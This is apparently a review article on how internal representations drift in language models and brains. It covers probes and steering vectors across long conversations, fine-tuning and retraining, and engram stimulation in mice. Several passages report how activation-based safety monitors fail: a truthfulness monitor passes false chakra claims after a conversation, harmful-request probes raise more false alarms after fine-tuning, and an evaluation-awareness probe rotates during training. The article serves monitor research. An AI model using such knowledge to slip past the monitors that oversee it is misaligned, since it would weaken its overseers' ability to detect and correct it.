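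They used the stricter probe on two longer conversations. In the first, which came from earlier research, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the second, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither of them, but the researchers inserted the scripts as if it had. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar pattern:

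| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

An answer about consciousness counts as "correct" if the researchers labelled it factual, as they did with denials that the model has subjective experiences. Some philosophers would dispute those labels, but the chakra questions are less open to dispute.

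The margin changed in much the same way whether the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself or used the script. In another script, two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as the two sides took turns.

Stories had a much weaker effect than conversations. In the story tests, the user asked for a story and the model's reply contained one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin for related questions. One about a language model that becomes conscious changed it more, but still much less than the conversations did. The stories also differed from the conversations in content, so the explicit fictional frame may not be the only reason for the weaker effect.

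The change is partly reversible. After the chakras conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticises them. The margin for chakra questions recovered substantially but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions got worse, although the model still answered about 95 percent of them correctly.

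These results come from a small number of conversations, and the evidence on long ones comes from a single family of models. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 changed in the same way as the largest version, but somewhat less, and the 4-billion version changed little. Qwen3 14B showed the same flip on opposite day. The other tests weren't suitable for it, because it got only 52 percent of the consciousness questions right even with no conversation.

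The results still cast doubt on one proposed safety measure, a monitor that uses a model's internal activity to flag answers that look non-factual. A monitor fitted to short prompts would have passed the false claims about chakras and flagged the corrections. A method that finds the direction without labelled answers did no better, often scoring below chance on topic-related questions after a conversation and sometimes on generic ones too.

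### How context rearranges concepts

Lampinen and colleagues followed a single direction, but context can also change how a whole set of concepts are arranged relative to one another, as Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "opera", at random on a four-by-four grid, then took a random walk across it and wrote down each word they reached. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only this list, and it had to predict which word could come next.

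The researchers averaged the activity vectors for each word over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. After 1,400 words, the points formed a recognisable grid. In a similar test, the researchers arranged the names of fruit and vegetables in a ring. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" lay close together, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26, they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the researchers had put them.

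To measure the change without relying on a plot, they calculated

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. E falls as neighbouring words move closer together. It would also fall if all the vectors shrank towards one point, so the researchers repeated the calculation after standardising the vectors and got similar but noisier results. E reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions started to improve rapidly. The new arrangement was therefore in place by the time the model could use it. In a preliminary test, interfering with the activity along the plotted directions also affected the predictions.

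A strong arrangement learned in training can persist through this process. The vectors for the days of the week normally form a ring in calendar order. When the researchers put the days on a new ring in scrambled order, the calendar ring stayed in the two directions of greatest variation, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still learned to follow the scrambled order. These directions are perpendicular by construction, so a readout using only the first two could still recover the calendar order. The hippocampal maps described earlier similarly represented the shape of an enclosure separately from the passage of time.

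More recent work suggests that the form of the context matters. *Context Is King* (2026) replaced examples with an explicit rule about how concepts relate. The rule determined whether the concepts formed a cycle or a branching tree, even when it conflicted with what the model had learned in training. Small models formed only a rough version of the new arrangement. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) examined the path of activity from token to token in Gemma 2. The path became consistently straighter in ordinary prose and in grid tasks like Park and colleagues', but not when the model had to answer questions or learn a task from a few examples.

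Hu and colleagues put about a thousand words into different sentence frames, which gives an idea of how much the shifts vary in less contrived text. On average, a word's shift deviated from the typical direction by about 38 to 50 degrees, where unrelated directions would give about 90. The shifts therefore had much in common, though a single vector describes them poorly. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and the shifts of concrete words tended to stay closer to the common direction than those of abstract words (−0.21 to −0.41).

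Hu and colleagues conclude that concepts are stable because the relations among them stay consistent, and flexible because context moves each one differently. Their evidence for stable relations, however, is mostly that different models arrange words alike after the same sentence. This doesn't show that one model keeps its arrangement when the sentence changes, and in Park and colleagues' experiment the arrangement did change. Ordinary sentence frames probably alter the relations less than a thousand-word random walk does, so the relations may well stay consistent across them, but testing this requires comparing contexts directly within one model.

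### The same push, a different result

Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering the model with a second direction, which they fitted to its activity just before it answers. Without a prior conversation, adding this direction made "yes" more likely for all questions, as intended. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "no" more likely. But for the consciousness questions, steering had a similar effect with and without the conversation. A direction that passes a test in one long conversation may therefore fail in another.

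Steering can also fail in short prompts. Braun counted failures on individual questions in Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. Steering failed on a question if it lowered the score of the answer showing the intended behaviour relative to the other answer, even if the model's choice stayed the same. On average across the 36 behaviours, vectors from every style of prompt worked in the intended direction, but between 29 and 43 percent of questions moved the wrong way, depending on the style. For single behaviours, the proportion ranged from 3 percent to 50 percent. A vector with no consistent effect would produce about 50 percent.

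Braun's seven styles of prompt differed in whether they included an instruction, some worked examples or the answer itself. Steering vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86 across styles. The least similar pairs came from one style that included the answer and one that stopped just before it. Some difference is to be expected there, because the model has to continue after the answer in one case and produce it in the other. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one style were mostly easy to steer with the others, but when one vector worked well on a question, another often worked badly.

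Braun's measurements also suggest why some behaviours are hard to steer. If the differences between paired prompts point in various directions, they partly cancel in the average, and the steering vector v comes out short. Braun calculated the ratio

M = (average length of the differences) / (length of v)

which is 1 if all the differences point the same way and larger otherwise. M was about 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and more than 4 for the hardest. If all the differences have the same length, the average cosine between a difference and v is 1/M. That puts a typical difference about 60 degrees away from v for the easiest behaviours and more than 75 degrees away for the hardest. Even when steering works well, v is a compromise among quite different directions.

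Robertson, Zhu and colleagues argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) that poor settings cause much of the unreliability. Braun steered every behaviour at one layer, but the best layer varies from concept to concept. Robertson and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength for each of 20 concepts in three models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. A useful vector often existed but took many attempts to find. Trying only the 15 layers where the differences agreed best reduced the average number of attempts needed to get within 5 percent of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2.

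For some concepts, a better search helps less, because the direction itself changes with the input. Robertson and colleagues measured this with five pairs of prompts per concept, each applied to the same 100 questions. They defined the *granularity* of a concept as

G = γ / A

where γ is the average cosine similarity between differences for the same question, and A is the average over all pairs of differences. If different prompts agree at 0.6 on any one question and the overall average is also 0.6, then G is 1 and the concept keeps one direction across questions. If the overall average is only 0.2, then G is 3, and the direction turns from question to question.

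Higher granularity went with a lower best steering score (a correlation of −0.46) and a longer search (0.44). Granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how well concepts can be steered, so it is a useful but limited warning, and researchers can calculate it before they steer anything. A single vector is a reasonable tool for concepts with a granularity near 1, which hold steady across questions. None of these tests involved a long conversation, so a concept that is stable from question to question could still shift in the way Lampinen and colleagues describe.

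### A new code for truth, or the same code for a role?

A negative margin has two main explanations. The network may have changed its code, so that the direction that used to mark true answers now marks false ones. Or the code may be unchanged, and the direction may always have marked what the speaker in the current text would hold to be true, rather than what is true. With no conversation in the context, that speaker is a truthful assistant, so the two explanations look alike.

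The generic questions are strong evidence against a general change of code. At the same point in the chakras conversation, the same probe correctly sorts answers to science questions, such as those about sound in a vacuum, but sorts answers about chakras backwards. If the code had reversed throughout, the probe would sort both backwards. The code might have changed for chakras alone, but the simpler explanation is that the character in the script has unusual views on chakras and ordinary views on science.

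Role-playing also fits the results of the other experiments better than a new code does. When two copies of a model argued, the margin changed whenever the speaker did. A story, in which the model's only role is author, had little effect. Lampinen and colleagues also favour this interpretation, whereas Bigelow and colleagues describe similar changes as updates to a model's beliefs. If these are beliefs, they last only for the conversation, because the weights don't change and each new conversation starts from exactly the same point.

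The stricter probe's result seems to conflict with this view, but the direction it found could mark what the model's character accepts as true. That direction still separated true answers from false ones on opposite day, when the model's role is to say false things. Anyone playing that game has to work out the right answer in order to give the wrong one, so what the character accepts as true differs from what it says. A character who believes in chakras doesn't need to work out the right answer before giving a wrong one.

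The steering reversal is harder to explain this way. If the direction before the answer had kept its meaning, and later layers had still used it the same way, adding it should have made "yes" more likely after the chakras conversation too. Either the code or its use must have changed at that point in the text. Lampinen and colleagues warn that activity before an answer plays a different role from activity during it, so this result doesn't overturn the reading of the probe experiments, but an unchanged code for the current role is probably not the whole explanation.

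Fitting a new probe after the chakras conversation would not show whether the network still represents the truth. The model got every chakra question wrong, so the true answer was always the one its character would reject, and a probe for truth would give the same results as a probe for rejection. A better test would use related questions that the character answers correctly about half the time. Researchers could fit a probe for truth to some of these questions and test it on the others. If it picked out the true answers even where the character was wrong, the network would still be representing the truth alongside the role. If only a probe for the character's opinion worked, that would suggest the network no longer represented the truth in a form that a linear probe could read.

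## What happens to a network's representations when its weights change?

A model's weights change during training but not during a conversation. Developers may teach a network further tasks, fine-tune it for a particular use, or train another network from different random starting weights. Researchers can save a copy of an artificial network before and after each change and choose exactly what it learns in between, so they can separate causes of drift that are very hard to separate in an animal.

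### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

A network that learns one task after another usually forgets the earlier ones, because new training overwrites weights that the old tasks needed. Si and Qin examined how several remedies for this affect a network's activity. Their image network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five at a time.

| Training method | What it protects | Result |
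|---|---|---|
| Naive training | Nothing | The network learned new tasks but quickly lost old ones |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Weights that mattered for earlier tasks | Activity hardly changed, but the network learned later tasks poorly |
| Learning without forgetting | The previous network's outputs | Activity drifted gradually, and old tasks survived better than with naive training |
| Replay | Performance on stored examples | Activity drifted steadily, while the network kept old tasks best and still learned new ones |

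Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for moving weights:

loss = error on the new task + (λ/2) Σ Fₖ (θₖ − θₖ*)²

Here θₖ is the current value of weight k, θₖ* is its value after an earlier task, and Fₖ estimates how much that task depended on it. A large λ strongly penalises changes to important weights. For replay, the researchers stored 300 images of each kind and mixed them into later training, so the weights could change without penalty as long as the network still recognised the old images.

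A recurrent network learned 18 short cognitive tasks, such as responding towards a stimulus or away from it. With replay, its accuracy on almost every earlier task stayed at 95 percent or more. Yet its activity on the first task showed representational drift. As the network learned the other 17 tasks, the correlation between its current and original full-trial activity on that task fell steadily to 0.59.

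van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, explain why replay permits this. When new learning changes the activity in one layer, the stored examples show the later layers how to adjust. Replay thus supplies the correct answers that a readout needs in order to follow a changing population.

Si and Qin tested whether a network can learn without its representations drifting. They trained the network with replay and added a penalty for any change in the activity evoked by a set of images from the first task. A stronger penalty reduced drift without lowering accuracy on the first task, but the network learned new tasks less well.

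Si and Qin acknowledge limits to comparing their networks with brains. Mixing stored examples into training does not model how hippocampal cells replay past activity during rest. Their results show that such a rule can produce drift resembling that in the cortex, but not that the brain uses it. The networks were also told which task they were performing, and the researchers did not vary the order of tasks. A stronger test would be to compare the rate and geometry of drift with long animal recordings, then disturb replay in the animals and see whether their drift changes. Drift in these networks grew with the number of new tasks, whereas Elyasaf and colleagues found that new experience slowed drift in the mouse hippocampus.

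### Drift from learning noise alone

A network can drift even if it is never trained on a new task. In the earlier example of a network with weights a and 1/a, every value of a solves the task equally well, so if a changes, nothing pulls it back. Training on one random example at a time repeatedly changes the weights slightly, which can move the network from one solution to another.

Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, shows that some of the nudges come from input that the network has learned to ignore. The simplest case is a single layer that turns an input x with n dimensions into an output y = Wx with m dimensions. It learns by Oja's rule, a version of the idea that connections strengthen between cells that are active together:

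ΔW = η y (x − Wᵀy)ᵀ

This rule makes the layer represent the m directions in which the input varies most and ignore the rest. Split the input into a part x₁ that the trained layer represents and a part x₂ that it ignores. The output is then Wx₁, and Wᵀy gives back x₁, so the update becomes

ΔW = η (Wx₁) x₂ᵀ

The ignored part of the input has no effect on the output but still changes the weights whenever it appears with a represented part. Each change tilts the layer slightly towards an ignored direction. Later updates correct the tilt, but the repeated tilts and corrections gradually rotate the output.

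When the represented directions have a variance of 1 and the ignored ones a much smaller variance λ, the rate of rotation is approximately

D = (η³λ²/8) (m − 1)(n − m)

Doubling the variance of the ignored input therefore makes drift four times as fast, and doubling the learning rate η makes it eight times as fast. If the layer ignores nothing (m = n), this kind of drift stops.

Random changes in the connections would add a term, (ησ²/4)(m − 1), which keeps growing as the output gets more dimensions. Here σ sets the size of the changes. With images of handwritten digits reduced to 20 dimensions, drift from learning noise first rose as Pashakhanloo gave the layer more outputs, then fell to zero at 20. When the connections had strong noise, drift only rose. Noise in the connections also rotates the output equally in all directions, which learning noise generally doesn't do.

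The derivations cover only linear networks, but a small nonlinear network that tracked a position on a ring behaved similarly. Its units came to respond most strongly to different positions, the similarities between its representations of positions stayed stable, and more variable distractors sped up the drift. Pashakhanloo suggests testing the idea in animals that must pick out one odour among others, because experimenters can control the number of distracting odours.

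van der Veldt and colleagues contrast this theory with Elyasaf and colleagues' result, but the two don't conflict directly. Pashakhanloo's distractors arrive mixed with the relevant input, while the mice met their new environments separately from the familiar track.

### Does drift help learning or only accompany it?

Artificial networks that learn many tasks in sequence can also lose *plasticity*, the ability to learn new things. Some remedies reset little-used weights or add noise, much as turnover replaces connections in a brain. Brains might drift in order to stay adaptable. Si and Qin's penalty experiment seems to support this, since the networks that drifted more learned new tasks better.

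van der Veldt and colleagues argue instead that drift is a by-product. On their account, replay and similar methods allow drift but do not benefit from it, and methods that preserve plasticity would cause drift if a network combined them with protection against forgetting. Si and Qin accept that their experiment can't settle the matter. Their penalty also restricts the solutions that training can reach, which could hurt learning whether or not drift itself is useful.

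The two-layer linear network from earlier supports the by-product view in at least one case. If someone rotates its hidden activity, cancels the rotation in the output weights, and continues training by ordinary gradient descent, the network will learn any later task exactly as it would have without the rotation. The change in the hidden code neither helps nor hinders learning. The freedom to move its weights helps a network learn, and drift is one visible result of that freedom. In a nonlinear network, some changes to the code might still be useful, for example if they leave fewer units active. Testing this would require varying drift while holding constant both what the network remembers and how far its weights move.

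### Do probes survive fine-tuning?

*Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts an already trained model to a particular purpose. Developers turn a *base model*, which only continues text, into a chatbot by training it on example conversations and then on preferences between answers. A company that monitors a model's activity with a probe may want to know whether it needs a new probe after each round of fine-tuning.

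Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Some harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process, used alarming words. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to two descendants of each base model, a chat version and a version trained on a stronger model's written reasoning.

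Fine-tuning rotated the direction pointing from harmless to harmful prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes ranked the prompts about as well as before. Their ranking was measured by *AUC*, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probes scored between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models, and their scores on the fine-tuned models ranged from 0.011 lower to 0.027 higher.

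A rotation of this size does little harm to an old probe. If the two groups of prompts form round clouds and the direction between them turns by θ, the probe still captures a share cos θ of their separation, which is 87 percent at 30 degrees. In the models trained on reasoning, the old probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation, more than the angles predicted in all four families. Apparently, part of the rotation went into directions along which the prompts hardly differ, where it has little effect on a probe.

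AUC depends only on the ranking, however, and a working monitor also needs a threshold. The probes' direction still worked for ranking after the models were trained on reasoning, but the fixed threshold produced more false alarms. On a separate set of benign prompts that sound harmful, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 percent in the base models and 38 to 68 percent in the models trained on reasoning.

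*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of probe on two smaller models and reached a less reassuring conclusion. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of tests after fine-tuning, but in only 1 to 3 percent after the weights were stored with fewer digits. Across all updates, AUC fell by that much in 57 percent of tests for probes that detect personal information and 8 percent for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The probes for unsafe requests used the same set of prompts as Tsatsos's probes, which explains part of the difference between the two papers.

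Results may also depend on where in the text a probe reads the activity. Duan's probes read the last token of the formatted prompt, just before the reply, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the plain prompt. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that position can matter. Laubrock asked six base models and their fine-tuned versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI, then exchanged activity between versions of two of the models. From the middle layers on, exchanging activity at positions after the text carried over the change in the model's answers, but exchanging it at the text itself did not.

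Duan's failures were also repairable. Retraining the probes on the new activity recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still present but encoded differently. In separate tests, realigning the new activity with the old repaired all 111 cases that needed it, without any labelled examples.

Some stages of fine-tuning change a direction more than others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracked a probe for whether a model is being tested through the published stages of two Olmo models. The direction in the base model differed from those in the later stages by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 degrees in the larger. The later stages differed from one another by less than 4 degrees. Most of the change came from the first round of training on example conversations, so checking a probe is most important after that round.

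Some probes even keep working through much of a model's original training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict how well a model would do on benchmarks. A probe trained on one model at step 400,000 still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2.6 million. The AUC of another type of probe, tested on a different model, fell from 0.67 to 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

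### The same information, used differently

In Laubrock's experiment, probes could separate human from AI texts, but the models could not do so in their own answers, and fine-tuning made those answers worse on average. With negated statements, probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect this distinction until fine-tuning corrected them.

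A little training can reverse how a model uses what it represents. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model then judged newspaper and textbook passages more accurately, but tended to give the opposite of the correct judgement for chat messages. The probes at the text itself hardly changed.

Another way to look inside a fine-tuned model is with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to describe activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

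h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Most z values are zero for any given token. The directions dⱼ are called *features*, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as legal language or computer code. Researchers can train the dictionary on a base model and then apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned version.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that comparing lists of z values can make a small change look large. After a small Gemma model learned a logical inference task, its activity vectors in a late layer still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, but the similarity between the lists of z values was only 0.56.

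Neither number is a good measure on its own. Activity vectors in language models contain a few very large entries that hardly vary, so cosine similarity can stay high even when all the other entries change. For example, (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although the two smaller entries have swapped. The z values can exaggerate a change, because a feature's value drops to zero when its strength falls just below its threshold.

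Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features active in new places. They trained dictionaries on six base models and used them to reconstruct the activity of the chat versions. Changing the text increased the reconstruction error more than changing the weights did. The error grew by about 5 percent when they switched the base model's input from ordinary web text to conversations, and by another 2 to 3 percent when they switched to the chat model.

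On the 13 to 17 percent of tokens where the two models' activity differed most, only 10 to 50 percent of the features active in either model were active in both, though the old dictionary still described the chat model's activity fairly well. Of the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in one base model, only 5 were also among the top 64 in its chat version. A direction built from the chat model's 64 features could control whether that model refused a request, while one built from the base model's 64 was much less effective. A feature can therefore keep its direction and still take on a new role.

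The choice of measure also affects studies of longer training. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) trained a language model through seven further rounds with each of three methods. The method that changed the model's activity on mathematical text the most, by 97 percent of its original size, also improved its predictions of that text the most. Another method changed the activity less but had the lowest CKA, 0.13. Each method was run only once, but the results show that a large change in activity or a low CKA does not necessarily mean that a model has become worse.

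### Steering a model after further training

A steering vector faces a harder test than a probe, because the new model must also respond to it as before. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested vectors that had been trained to improve a model's mathematics, by moving them between the base, chat and mathematical versions of the same model. Score the result as

(accuracy with the borrowed vector − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with the model's own vector − accuracy with none)

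On a scale where 0 means a borrowed vector is useless and 1 means it works as well as the model's own, scores for several pairings ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. Borrowed vectors therefore helped, but lost much of the benefit.

Developers can also build steering into the weights before anyone fine-tunes the model. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this with a direction d that makes answers shorter. Each table of weights W that writes to the residual stream became

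W + a d(dᵀW)

which amplifies whatever the table already writes along d. Across five models, the average answer to a request for a brief summary fell from 108 tokens to 61. The researchers then trained the models on general instructions, with few examples that specifically encouraged long answers.

The average length rose only to 69, but the models differed greatly. In the three Llama models, answers stayed as short or became shorter. In Qwen3-14B, about 70 percent of the effect disappeared, and in SOLAR-10.7B, answers returned to their original length. When the fine-tuning was instead based on a model of human preferences, the effect persisted in all five models.

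Further training had barely changed the edit, even where the behaviour returned. Across all their experiments, which included a second behaviour, Glass and colleagues found that training restored at most 0.8 percent of the original weights' strength along d. The models were evidently producing long answers in another way. Someone who checked the weights only for the steering direction would have concluded that the intervention was intact.

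Fine-tuning can also give a model a new reaction to steering. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) asked models whether they detected an injected thought, sometimes while adding a concept's vector to their activity. The base version of Gemma 3 27B said yes about 40 percent of the time with or without a vector. The chat version sometimes said yes when a vector was added, but never when there was none. Tests of an Olmo model at different stages of training traced this ability to training on preferences between answers. So a vector that only changed what a model talked about before fine-tuning may also cause the fine-tuned model to report an injected thought.

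### Training again from another random start

There is no reason to expect single units to match across two separately trained networks. Swapping two units in a network's starting weights, then training it on the same data in the same order, produces the same network with those two units swapped. Which unit ends up with which role therefore depends on the random starting weights.

Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid this problem by looking for features instead of units, but their results also depend on random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoders' starting weights. When each autoencoder had 131,000 features, only 30 percent of the features were shared. The language model was the same each time, so the differences came entirely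 from the autoencoders. Finding different features in two models is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the models differ.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and predict the next token. The other features have little effect individually, but together they can cover the same part of the space from one run to the next. Suppose one dictionary describes a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). No feature in one dictionary has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any feature in the other, yet both describe the same plane.

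To compare the language models themselves, researchers run the same text through both and fit a linear map with an offset:

h₂ ≈ A h₁ + p

Here h₁ and h₂ are the two models' activity vectors. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used such maps to move probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The moved probes worked reasonably well on most test datasets, but not on those about programming languages and human languages. Retraining those probes on the same features restored their accuracy, so the map had kept the necessary information, but the original probes combined it in the wrong way. The paper also reports that mapped steering vectors can work well.

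*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses the same approach to steer a large model with vectors from a smaller one in the same family. It reports that the vectors can keep their effect. The paper maps a steering vector v to Av + p, but a steering vector is a difference between two activity vectors, so the offset p cancels and the natural translation is Av. Adding p gives every translated vector the same shift regardless of the concept, so a fair test should compare the result with adding p alone.

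If h₂ = Ah₁, a steering vector v becomes Av in the second model, but a probe with weights w must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to give the same scores. The two translations are the same when A is a rotation, but otherwise they can differ greatly. For example, if A stretches the first axis tenfold, a steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), while a probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), 79 degrees away. Using a translated probe as a steering vector could therefore push the second model in largely the wrong direction.

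### Are networks converging on a shared geometry?

Some researchers think that networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, because they all model the same world. This idea, often called the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, predicts that two good models will have representations with similar geometries even if the models differ in size or design.

The linear maps between Pythia models are evidence for some common structure, and so is Hu and colleagues' finding that how context shifts word representations in one language model helps predict the shifts in another. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* proposes an explanation: models trained on the same data build their representations from the same underlying features. Braun and colleagues' analysis of linear networks suggests a possible mechanism. If a network must tolerate noise in its weights, the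 training data determine the geometry of its representations, so separate networks trained on the same data would end up with the same geometry.

The same analysis also gives the clearest argument against convergence as a general rule. Without such a pressure, networks that behave identically on a task can arrange their hidden activity in almost any way.

A successful linear map between two models is also weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because one can exist even when the models differ in which inputs are closest together. For example, if one model places three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is the nearest neighbour of the first. If another model stretches the first axis tenfold, the second input is at (10, 0) and the third is now nearest to the first. A linear map still converts one arrangement into the other perfectly. Evidence for convergence has to come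 from comparing the distances between inputs, with enough inputs to avoid the inflated CKA scores described earlier.

The models in these comparisons also share much of their training text, so their agreement may come from that text rather than from the world it describes. Training similar models on separate collections of text, matched in subject and quality, would help distinguish the two. For now, the evidence supports a weaker claim than convergence on one geometry: language models trained on similar text share a good deal of structure that a linear map can recover, and some kinds of information carry over better than others.

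## What happens when researchers impose a chosen pattern on a brain?

Researchers can do something like activation steering to a brain by driving chosen cells with light, passing current through an electrode, or showing pictures designed to produce a particular response. This lets them test what happens when they bring back an old pattern, as well as record whether it still occurs naturally. The two methods can lead to different conclusions.

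### Driving the cells of a memory

To reactivate a memory, experimenters first have to mark its cells while it forms. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) marked cells in the dentate gyrus of mice. Strongly active neurons there switch on a gene called c-fos. The researchers linked this gene to the production of channelrhodopsin-2, a protein that makes a cell fire when blue light reaches it. The drug doxycycline blocks the link, so they withdrew the drug when they wanted to mark cells.

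The researchers withdrew the drug for two days and then gave the mice foot shocks in one box, which marked the cells active there. With the drug restored, they put the mice in a different box, where nothing bad had happened, and switched the light on and off. The mice froze, a sign of fear, about 15 percent of the time when the light was on, and significantly less when it was off.

Mice that return to the place of a shock typically freeze about 60 percent of the time. Stimulation produced less freezing, partly because the method also marked cells that were active in the home cage during the two drug-free days. With only one drug-free day, freezing rose to about 25 percent. Stimulating both sides of the brain instead of one raised it to about 35 percent.

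The effect depended on which cells the light activated. Mice that had visited the shock box without being shocked had about as many marked cells as mice that had been shocked there, but light did not make them freeze. Light also failed to cause freezing in mice that had been shocked in one box but whose cells had been marked in a different, harmless box.

Liu and colleagues found the effect on all five test days, with no clear change from day to day. They couldn't have tested it much later, because the light-sensitive protein had disappeared by 30 days. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports a longer test. Researchers marked cells in 17-day-old mice, an age at which mice form memories that they later can't recall. When the animals were 63 days old, light still made them freeze more than controls that had never received a shock.

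### Why an old pattern can still work

These results seem to conflict with recordings from the hippocampus, where a CA1 place cell has only about a 15 percent chance of being a place cell again a month later. In their review *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, Zaki and Cai (2024) treat it as an open question whether a memory is stored in a fixed or a changing set of cells.

An old pattern of neural activity can keep its effect after it has stopped occurring. Suppose a memory produces the pattern (1, 0) across two neurons on day 1, and a cell that triggers freezing receives input from them with weights (1, 0). Its input is 1. By day 30 the memory produces (0, 1) instead, and the cell has gained a connection from the second neuron without losing the first, so its weights are now (1, 1). Either pattern would now give it an input of 1. An experimenter who recorded the two neurons would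 find no overlap between the two days, but one who imposed the day-1 pattern on day 30 would still trigger freezing.

The experiment with young mice shows such a separation. Being in the box no longer frightened the mice, but using light to reactivate the cells that had been active on their first visit did. Neuroscientists use the term *silent engram* for a memory that light can trigger but natural cues can't (an engram is the physical trace of a memory).

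Differences between brain areas may also explain part of the conflict. Most recordings of drift in the hippocampus come from CA1, whereas Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same dentate gyrus cells became active each time an animal returned to a place. What those cells represent may still change. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* cites research in which new neurons gradually made memory cells in this area less specific, so that fear spread to other places. Freezing is too crude a measure to detect this, because a mouse freezes whether it remembers a particular box or is merely afraid.

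The light makes all the marked cells fire together at a rate the experimenter chooses, whatever each cell did during learning, so it also doesn't recreate the original activity vector. According to *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, stimulating the dentate gyrus at 20 pulses a second brings back a memory, but 4 pulses a second work better in CA1 and the prefrontal cortex.

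### A few chosen neurons in the visual cortex

Holographic stimulation gives much finer control. A device shapes laser light into many small beams, each aimed at one neuron, while a microscope records the activity of those neurons and their neighbours.

Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, trained mice to lick when they saw one moving grating (the "go" stimulus) and not when they saw another at right angles to it. In V1 of trained mice, a group of about 14 neurons fired reliably together for the go stimulus. The researchers scored performance as

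performance = share of go trials with a lick − share of no-go trials with a lick

The researchers first stimulated 6 to 13 neurons outside the group while the go stimulus was on the screen. The group's activity fell, and the mice's performance dropped from 81.5 to 66.8 percent. The researchers then made the gratings fainter, so that the mice did worse, and used a statistical model to find the neurons whose activity best predicted that of the rest of the group. Stimulating just two of these neurons reactivated the whole group and improved performance.

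Stimulating two such neurons with light could make a mouse lick even with nothing on the screen, but only when the rest of the group also became active. The licking therefore seems to depend on the pattern rather than the light itself. But alertness might make a mouse more likely both to complete the pattern and to lick, so this comparison alone does not prove that the pattern caused the lick. The drop in performance when the researchers disrupted the group is better evidence of a causal role.

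Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, used light to activate about 30 neurons at a time, chosen because they preferred vertical or horizontal gratings. Neurons that the light did not target also became active, and these were more likely to share the targets' preference than to have the opposite one. To rule out stray light as the cause, the researchers excluded every neuron they had ever stimulated or that lay close to one, which removed 46 percent of their recordings. The remaining activity resembled the response to a real grating, and mice that had learned to tell the two gratings apart made the correct choice when light activated the targeted neurons and no grating was shown. In a separate project, *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, a decoder trained only on responses to real gratings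 could also classify activity patterns evoked by light.

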